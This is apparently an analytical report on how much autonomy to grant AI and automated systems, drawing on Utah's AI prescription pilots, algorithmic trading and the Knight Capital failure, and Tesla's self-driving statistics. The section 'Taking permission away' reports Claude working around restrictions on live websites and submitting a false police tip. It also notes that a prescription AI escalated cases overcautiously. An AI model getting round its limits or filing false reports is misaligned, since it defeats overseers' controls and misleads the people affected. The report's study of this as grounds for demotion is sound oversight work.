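Utah uses staged permission with real patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of particular rules for a company for up to 12 months at a time, if the relevant regulator agrees. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common conditions. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

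The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides Doctronic's renewal pilot into three phases and lists rates to measure in each, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce does give pass marks for Legion Health's renewal pilot, which must exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests and then 99% on the next 1,000.

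Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions, though only for a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. The table applies the 3/n rule to the planned samples, assuming that reviewers find no severe errors and would have noticed any that occurred.

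| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Later checks | Upper limit after the first stage | Upper limit after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample | 3% | 0.6% |

After 100 clean cases, Nolla's AI could therefore still make a severe error in as many as 3 of every 100 prescriptions. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream if the worst likely result is a rash, but it would be far too high for heart medicine. Much of the protection for patients comes from restricting the AI to mild treatments, since 100 cases are too few to rule out such errors. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from expanding into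 services outside its approved proposal and from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service.

With a sample of only 250 requests, a system whose long-run agreement rate is below the threshold can still pass. To exceed 98% agreement, Legion Health's AI can have at most four disagreements with physicians. A system that physicians agree with 97% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of passing.

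The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter conditions for pilots that start new treatments. Two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that require it to refuse or escalate. The last stage has monthly audits of at least 10% of cases, whereas Nolla's plan has weekly samples.

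The value of the rule on hard stops depends on how many patients have a condition that should stop the AI. If only five of the first 100 do, catching all five is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. The state could get much better evidence by sending in test patients who all have such a condition.

Doctronic's early results show the difference between agreement and accuracy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

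The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. Having the second physician also review a sample of the accepted renewals would have made the test fairer. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review. Physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated for clinical reasons.

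Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the state should treat tuning like any other update and test the system again before the next phase.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and the signatories objected that the AI would authorise renewals without the clinical oversight they considered necessary. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time, and invited the board to review the data.

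The state's answer is a reasonable defence of the first phase if the physicians read carefully, which planted errors would test. But the answer doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when the AI's renewals go out before physicians check them. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. If he is right, opening a stage too late also does harm. But Utah can't yet weigh that harm against the risk of opening one too early. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents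 and no robust evidence of benefits. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### Permission for one kind of work at a time

The state later changed Doctronic's first gate. The original terms required only 250 cases in total across about 190 approved drugs, so a good result might have come almost entirely from blood-pressure tablets. Now each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office still has to approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat.

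The new rule applies the 1.2% limit to each group instead of to the mixture. It is slower for drugs that few people take, as it should be, because the state has less evidence about them.

An agent's success rate can vary widely by type of work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company's research agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Granting the same autonomy for all work based on the 46% would be too strict for monitoring and far too generous for serving code.

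An average also changes when the mix of tasks changes. With equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the combined success rate would be 52%. If monitoring made up 90% of the tasks, it would be 74%, even though the agents had not improved at either. A team that wanted its agent promoted could raise its success rate by giving it more of the easier tasks.

Only tasks that agents finished unaided should count towards permission to work alone, so the operator needs to count those separately. In September, Fortune (2026) covered an earlier OpenAI post reporting that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Such a record is good evidence for letting agents work with a person available.

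A high success rate isn't enough to grant an agent more autonomy. An agent that monitors training runs well might still miss the one fault that wastes a week of computing, while an agent that writes poor serving code does little harm if tests reject the code. A retailer therefore needs to define its agent's action classes by consequence first, then measure the agent within each class. If results differ within a class, the retailer can split it further, for example by separating refunds under 50 dollars into those for wrong sizes and those for missing parcels.

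### Taking permission away

According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but in October 2026 it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

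The harm was small, so a trigger based only on losses would not have prompted this decision. Getting around a restriction is a reason to demote an agent even when no harm follows, because every later limit depends on the agent staying within it. For the same reason, under the gate table, any attempt to get around a limit closes the grant for small refunds. One attempt to split a 900-dollar refund would be enough, even if the customer was owed the money.

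Anthropic also cut off access for every internal evaluation, including those in which nothing had gone wrong. This makes sense while investigators don't know which other evaluations have the same fault. However, testing an agent on copies of websites can't fully show how it would behave on live ones.

One of the incidents shows why a gate should measure recovery time. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it did little damage. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that two months passed before anyone detected and reported it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". An agent that paid the maximum of 250 false refunds a day for two months could lose 750,000 dollars.

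Utah's rules also reduce an AI system's autonomy before anyone knows what caused a problem. In a pilot that starts new treatments, the company must tell the state within 24 hours of a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription in advance.

The requirements for restoring the agent's permission should depend on what went wrong. If the courier's new photo format caused the errors and the courier restores the old one, the agent and its inputs are the same as before, so most of its record still applies. The retailer can restart with the initial cap of 100 refunds and return to the full grant once those have gone well. If engineers had to change the agent, they should rerun the old cases, including every one that failed, and then collect a new full-size sample. If nobody can find the cause, the agent should stay in propose-only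 operation, because a month without errors could mean that the same conditions haven't come up again.

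## What does automated trading show?

Trading firms had to decide how much freedom to give software long before language model agents existed. They usually run a new program in simulation before letting it trade real money, so they have plenty of evidence on how well simulated records predict live performance. This evidence suggests that simulated records are a rather weak basis for trusting a program and that hard limits are a better one.

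### From backtest to live money

In a backtest, a program trades on past prices. In paper trading, it receives live prices, but its orders go to a simulated account. The firm then lets it trade a small amount of real money and raises the limits if that goes well.

| Trading step | Closest match for the refund agent | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Rerunning old requests | Thousands of cases overnight, all from the past |
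| Paper trading | Shadow mode | Cases that did not exist when developers built the program |
| Small live capital | Refunds under 50 dollars, with a cap on their number | Real responses to real actions |
| Larger limits | A wider grant | Effects that appear only at a larger scale |

A paper trading account needs no incumbent or reviewers, because later prices show what each simulated trade would have earned. The results are therefore easy to collect, but profit is a much noisier measure than an error rate.

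Some trading firms also use a form of propose-only operation, in which a trader must authorise orders before they go out. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, still counts this as algorithmic trading if the software chose the price, timing or quantity. The firm must therefore follow the rules on testing and limits even when a person approves the orders.

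### What a simulated order leaves out

Suppose a program predicts that a share price will rise by a few cents and buys 10,000 shares. Sellers are offering 2,000 shares at $20.02, 3,000 at $20.03 and 5,000 at $20.04. A simple simulator fills the whole order at the best price, $20.02. In a real market, the order uses up the cheapest offers and the remaining shares cost more, an effect called market impact.

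An hour later the program sells. Buyers want 2,000 shares at $20.05, 3,000 at $20.04 and 5,000 at $20.03, and the simulator again uses the best price, $20.05, for every share. Fees are half a cent per share to buy and another half cent to sell.

| | Paper, 10,000 shares | Real, 10,000 shares | Real, 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying | $200,200 | $200,330 | $20,020 |
| Proceeds of selling | $200,500 | $200,370 | $20,050 |
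| Fees | $100 | $100 | $10 |
| Result | $200 profit | $60 loss | $20 profit |

The strategy would have made money in a live test with 1,000 shares but loses money at ten times that size. Good results with small capital are therefore weak evidence of how a strategy will perform at larger limits. The refund agent has a similar problem, because fraudsters may overlook 100 automatic refunds but notice 250 a day.

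A program can avoid chasing the price by setting its own and waiting, but then its order joins a queue. Suppose that on 100 occasions it offers to buy 100 shares at $20.00, behind other traders' orders for a total of 5,000 shares at that price. Each time, the price touches $20.00. On 60 occasions it then rises to $20.03, and on the other 40 it falls to $19.96. A simulator that fills every order shows gains of $180 and losses of $160, for a profit of $20.

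In the real market, the program gets its shares only after sellers have filled every order ahead of it. That happens all 40 times the price falls, but perhaps only 15 of the 60 times it rises. The program's gains shrink to 45 dollars while its losses stay at 160, for a net loss of 115 dollars. Some of those sellers may have known why the price was about to fall, and the simulator doesn't include such sellers.

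*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a careful test of STEWARD, a language-model system that traded for 102 days in a brokerage paper account with 100,000 dollars. The broker simulated its trades against live quotes. Prices, timing and rejected orders were real, but the test left out the effect of the trades on market prices. This omission probably matters little unless the system manages far more money, because an account of that size would hardly move the price of a large company's shares.

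### Picking the best of many

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a safe investment's, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the safe investment by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, tested whether a high Sharpe ratio in a backtest predicts a high one later. They compared the backtests of 888 strategies written on Quantopian, a website for building trading programs, with each strategy's performance on at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for strategies that their developers had backtested more often.

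Some of this is noise in the later period. For a strategy with little skill, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or 1.4 for six months. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, knowing them exactly would explain only a third of the variation over six months, and the backtests explained far less than that.

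A more likely cause is selection. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 strategies that have no skill on one year of data, so each score has a standard error of about 1. Most strategies will score between −2 and 2, but the best is expected to score about 3.2, which looks impressive if the developer reports only that one. With five years of data, the best would still score about 1.4. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that far fewer attempts can be enough to produce a misleadingly high score. Most analysts don't report how many strategies they tried.

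Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this. They start with the ratio that the best of N strategies without skill would be expected to reach:

$$SR_0=\sigma\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios among the strategies tried, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. They then ask how far the reported ratio SR exceeds this benchmark:

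$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,SR+\frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

T is the number of periods with a recorded return, such as trading days, and both ratios are for a single period. Skewness, s, measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis, k, measures how often extreme returns occur. A strategy that earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a lot has negative skewness, which makes the denominator larger and a good result less convincing. This adjustment serves the same purpose as counting severe errors separately.

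The table applies the formula to an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5, measured over one year of normally distributed daily returns, with σ equal to 1.

| Strategies tried | Best ratio expected without skill | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 23% |

The formula is approximate, and the exact benchmark for 1,000 strategies is 3.24. The same year of trading is strong evidence of skill if the developer tried one strategy, but almost no evidence if they tried 100.

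The retailer does something similar when it chooses among versions of its agent. Suppose it tests 20 combinations of models and instructions on 500 old requests, and every combination has a true error rate of 6%. If their errors are independent, the best one will, on average, show an error rate of about 4% on the old requests and 6% on 500 new ones. This gap is smaller when the versions share most of their mistakes, because their measured error rates differ less.

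Gates have the same weakness. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing a gate and engineers submit 20 bad versions, each tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The retailer should therefore log every version it tries, including those that engineers discarded after an hour. It should also choose the winner on one set of requests and test it on a separate set.

Adjusting for the number of attempts can't fix a test that reveals the answers. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a language model searched for trading strategies while software logged every trial and deflated the results to account for the number of trials. No active strategy survived in the most heavily arbitraged market tested. But when the study planted a strategy that used future prices, deflation alone did not expose it. The refund agent would have a similar advantage if it read the order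 record after an employee had paid the refund.

### Language-model traders

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 AI trading methods on 2025 cryptocurrency prices. They then ran the best method from each family in a paper account on an exchange from 4 June to 21 September 2026, and used the best few of those to trade real money for the last four weeks. They kept each method's settings fixed throughout. The table shows total returns for some of the methods.

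| Method | Backtest on 2025 | Backtest on June–September 2026 | Paper trading, June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATs (neural network) | 71.7% | −15.9% | −8.8% |
| TCN (neural network) | 62.9% | −35.2% | −33.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 41.9% | 34.0% | 27.5% |
| MacroHFT (reinforcement learning) | −10.1% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek (language model) | −43.3% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Qwen (language model) | −68.6% | 11.4% | 37.8% |
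| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

The two best methods in the 2025 backtest both lost money in 2026, and the worst nearly came first. Across the 14 methods that have both a 2025 backtest and paper account results, the rank correlation between the two is −0.48. The correlation between the paper account and a backtest over the same weeks is 0.96. This suggests that the change in the market caused most of the difference between the 2025 backtest and the paper account, and that the backtest's simulated orders caused little of it. The 14 methods come from a few families that tend to do well or badly together, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that a bad backtest predicts good results.

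A paper account is also a simulation, so the 0.96 is no evidence about market impact. The live stage is a better test of market impact because it used real orders, but it can show little about skill. Yu and colleagues picked its methods by their alpha in paper trading, which is the return beyond what their exposure to market movements would predict. That selection alone would likely make alpha fall somewhat with real money. The live stage also lasted only four weeks. Over that period, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 3.6, so even a skilled trader could easily have a bad month.

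The choice of measure also mattered. A gate based on alpha alone would have promoted DeepSeek, which had the highest alpha of all 32 methods in the 2025 backtest but lost 43% of its money.

Most published studies of language-model traders end long before the models trade real money. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. Of these tests, 51% deducted no trading costs, and the median test covered 12 months. Only six papers tested live or on incoming data. Seven adjusted their results for the number of attempts. Another 23 reported a count, but 13 of those counts were of repeated runs of one strategy rather than different strategies.

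Only 13 papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. In a 12-month test, the best of about 30 strategies with no predictive skill would be expected to match that by chance. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the papers came from a curated collection, language models coded them, and Zhang sells research tools in this area. Zhang released the codes and supporting quotes, so others can check them.

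Language models add a problem that older trading software didn't have. A model trained in 2025 may have read what happened to share prices in 2024, so a backtest on 2024 could measure what it remembers instead of how well it trades. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites StockBench, a benchmark that used prices from March to July 2025 to avoid this. Most agents did no better than buying the shares and holding them. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes another approach, which is to hide company names and dates from the model.

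Some strategies built on language models perform well in periods the model could not have memorized. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) built a trading strategy from news articles processed by Llama-2, whose training data ended in September 2022. From 2023 to 2025, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.57, higher than strategies built on two other models, and its returns showed no obvious break at the training cutoff. This evidence covers only 35 months and concerns a model that processes news, not an agent that chooses its own trades, but it is a reason to test for leakage rather than assume it.

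A rising market can also make an agent look skilled, because any agent that mostly buys will do well when prices rise (*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, 2026). The retailer can check whether its refund agent's results are similarly misleading by comparing the agent with a trivial rule, such as "always pay", on the same requests.

The most basic mistake is to credit the wrong system. In *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026), a paper-trading account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the main American share index gained 14.4%. The account took more risk, falling 26.8% from its peak at one point, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's. But fixed fallback code made all the trades, so the account's results aren't evidence of how well the language model trades. The refund agent's shadow log should likewise record which model and code produced each decision.

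Agents built on the same model can have very different records. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents, all running on one Qwen model, that traded users' real money for 21 days. It concludes that the software and settings around the model determined how the agents behaved. A retailer that uses the same model as another company, but without that company's limits and tools, therefore can't rely on the other company's track record.

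### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software malfunctioned, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the malfunction. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

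The fault began years earlier. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

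In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. The code reused an on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

A staged rollout is supposed to reveal such a fault while its effects are still small. This one probably couldn't, because the new programme hadn't opened, so none of its orders had arrived. The lack of incidents during the rollout was therefore no evidence of how the eighth server would handle those orders.

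On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first came at about 8:01, an hour and a half before trading opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others.

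While the orders continued, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made it worse by exposing the old Power Peg code on those servers too. Reverting to an earlier version is a common way to demote software, but it is safe only if that version is safe. If the refund agent misbehaves, the retailer should first cut off its payment command, then choose which version to run.

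Knight's trades also moved market prices, an effect that a paper account would not have shown. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume, and prices moved by more than 10%.

### Testing and limits at Knight

A shadow run could have caught the fault only if Knight had sent test orders with the reused setting through all eight live servers while blocking the servers' output. A test on a separate machine running the new code would have passed.

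The test would also have needed to simulate trades. If outgoing orders were simply discarded, even a router that worked correctly might have kept sending them, because the customer's order would never have been filled. With simulated trades, the eighth server would have stood out because it would have kept sending orders after it had bought enough. The SEC suggests a simpler remedy: having a second technician check the installation.

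Unlike tests like these, a limit can work against faults that nobody anticipated. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion and, if they grew at an even pace, passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at that point would have kept the loss tiny, whatever the cause.

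The router also had no check that compared the orders going out with those coming in. Its price limit didn't apply to orders that customers had sent before the market opened, and all 212 had been sent before then. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm. Knight also had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. With a clear procedure, staff might have stopped the router within minutes.

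Knight had also received a warning that tests could affect live trading. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster drill with test data, and on Monday one of its desks kept using that data to quote prices in the live market. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

### What regulators require

The United States already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year. Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied. It later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

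EU rules cover more of the path to live trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), which became Regulation 2017/589, requires firms to do the following:

| Point in an algorithm's life | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before live trading | Test it in a separate environment, and have a designated person authorise its deployment |
| At deployment | Set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of trading venues |
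| After a substantial change | Test again, and record who made and approved the change |
| During trading | Block oversized or badly priced orders, and generate alerts within five seconds |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Disable the system until a designated person turns it back on |
| In an emergency | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality" |

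The limits at deployment apply even if the algorithm has already traded successfully on another venue. A firm may adjust its limits with experience, but it may not remove them, no matter how many clean trades or months it accumulates. The effect ceiling in the refund agent's gates is similar.

The emergency function can cancel orders that haven't executed, but it can't undo trades that have, and the same limitation affects refunds. By the time Knight's staff understood the problem, most of the damage was in completed trades.

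ESMA's non-binding briefing advises firms to consider testing again after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Traders shouldn't be able to get around a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Firms should also check the running total of the smaller orders against the original order, to catch a program stuck in a loop. That check would have stopped Power Peg, and the retailer needs the same check for an agent that pays 900 dollars as twenty refunds of 45 dollars.

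Recent reviews suggest that trading firms have taken limits on trading more seriously than testing. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms and found that all had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The firms also introduced algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. But some firms' simulation tests lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions, and some firms had no formal written procedure for deployment. The FCA required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

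The EU-wide findings were less favourable, even on limits. After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had such controls, but that their implementation and governance were "often divergent and not always robust". The British sample was small and covered only firms that trade with their own money, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Knight also had limits, and would have passed an inspection that checked only whether they existed. To find out whether a limit works, someone has to send an order that exceeds it and see whether the system blocks the order.

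## What does self-driving show?

Carmakers can collect far more shadow data than any retailer or trading firm could, because their customers are driving anyway. Some have tested on public roads with a safety driver, and a few have then removed the driver. Self-driving is therefore a good case for checking whether the evidence from one stage predicted what happened at the next.

### Tesla's shadow mode

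When Tesla announced its new self-driving hardware in October 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the software would first run in shadow mode in customers' cars. Tesla would record what the software would have done and, after an accident, check whether the software would have avoided it. The company planned to show regulators the results as evidence that its software drove more safely than people.

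In February 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International quoted a letter in which Tesla described shadow mode to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Features ran in the background of hundreds of thousands of cars "without actuating vehicle controls", and Tesla compared their output with what the drivers did. Tesla drove no miles in autonomous mode on California's public roads during the reporting year the letter covered. According to Electrek, Tesla reported a single autonomous run of 12.2 miles for 2019 and said it still tested mainly in shadow mode.

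Tesla has published many safety figures since then, but apparently no agreement rate or error rate from shadow mode. The published figures come from cars that the software was steering while a driver watched. Without the shadow-mode results, outsiders can't check whether they predicted how the software performed when it was steering.

Shadow mode suits some parts of driving. At a Tesla event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, explained how Tesla trained software to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. The software made its predictions in shadow mode, and moments later the cameras showed whether the other car had moved over. Tesla collected the wrong predictions, retrained the software and repeated the cycle before letting the predictions affect how the car drove. These results are trustworthy because a prediction made in shadow mode can't change what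 the other driver does.

Shadow mode can't, however, show where a steering error would have led. Suppose the software would have drifted 20 centimetres towards the kerb on a bend. The log shows a small disagreement, but the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the drift never happens. Small deviations can matter a lot, as in the driving benchmark where rotating a car by 4 degrees made it fail turns it normally handled. Shadow mode also can't show whether a lorry would have slowed down if the software had pulled out in front of it.

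Musk's plan to study accidents would also have favoured the software, because crashes it would have avoided are much easier to find than crashes it would have caused. When a human crashes, engineers can check whether the software would have braked in time. But if the software would have caused a crash, the human usually prevents it just by driving normally, leaving only one more disagreement among millions in the log.

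### The Tempe crash

A safety driver has a harder job than an employee who approves refund drafts. A draft waits until someone reads it, but a car keeps moving unless the driver intervenes, and the driver often has only a second or two to do so.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

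Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove. It relied on the safety driver to intervene instead. According to the NTSB, she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

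The NTSB also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. The company had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

The crash shows that a supervised mile without an incident can prove little. If a driver looks at a phone for ten miles and nobody steps into the road, the log will record ten supervised miles without an incident, even though the driver wasn't supervising.

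### Counting takeovers

For years California made companies report each disengagement, or each time the safety driver took over or the software gave up control. Journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements.

Large differences in intervention rates were still informative. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California. A 400-fold gap is hard to explain by differences in roads and drivers alone, and it was a good reason to keep Uber's cars under close supervision.

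Smaller differences are much harder to interpret. A company can lower its count by testing on quiet roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. A cautious driver may take over when the software would have handled the situation, and an inattentive one may miss a real danger, which then goes uncounted. As with corrections to the refund agent's drafts, the count depends on both how many errors the software makes and what share of them the human catches.

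Tesla's 2019 record of no disengagements came from a 12.2-mile run, which by the 3/n rule rules out only rates above about one disengagement every 4 miles. The California DMV said that disengagement reports were "not intended to compare one company with another". Its newer reporting rules focus on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic. Companies can still define some of these events generously, but hard braking leaves a measurable trace whether or not the safety driver was paying attention.

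### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches. In November 2025, the company claimed that cars using FSD had one-seventh as many major collisions as the US average. A major collision is, roughly, one severe enough to set off an airbag.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that comparing FSD with the average American car overstates FSD's safety advantage. The average car is more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. On highways, Tesla reported about 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD, compared with 1.5 million for the US average. But Teslas driven manually, with automatic braking and similar features, went about 5 million. Compared with those Teslas, FSD's advantage is about 1.8-fold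 rather than sixfold.

Koopman doubts even the 1.8 figure. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active within the last 5 seconds, while the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore not count a crash that FSD set in motion if the driver took over 8 seconds before impact. Its database may also miss crashes that destroy the car's transmitter. People may also use FSD mostly on easier roads and in good weather. Koopman concludes that FSD could be safer or more dangerous than manual driving, and that the data aren't enough to tell which.

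Tesla says it calculated the US average by dividing the miles driven by all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. The government's crash data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company assumed that the split in its own manually driven cars applies to the whole country. It estimated minor collisions in the same way. The published US rates for highways and minor collisions therefore depend partly on data from Tesla's own cars. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could push the average up or down, but says the comparison within its own fleet shows a "clear and undeniable" benefit.

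The main evidence in Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard supporting the company's request for exemptions from European rules, is a comparison of FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features. The dashboard covers nearly 2 billion FSD miles driven in North America in 2025. Cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the road type.

Separating the types of road answers one of Koopman's objections, since 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. But Tesla says it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose that on one type of road both FSD and humans have 1 crash per million easy miles and 5 per million difficult miles. If 95% of FSD miles are easy but only 70% of manual miles are, FSD will have 1.2 crashes per million miles and manual driving 2.2, so FSD will appear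 45% safer even though the two are equally safe in the same conditions.

The dashboard also reports 793,000 miles of FSD testing in eight European countries, without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one such collision per 264,000 miles, but Tesla decides which collisions count as FSD's fault. Another study tested FSD in more than 230,000 encounters with features such as crosswalks and traffic lights in six European cities. These tests are better evidence about particular skills. For example, FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, and none of the roughly 77 failures was safety-critical.

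All of these figures measure a car and a driver together. The dashboard itself lists the driver's ability to take over as one reason for the low collision rates. Even if every objection to the statistics were wrong, the statistics would not show how the car drives with nobody in it.

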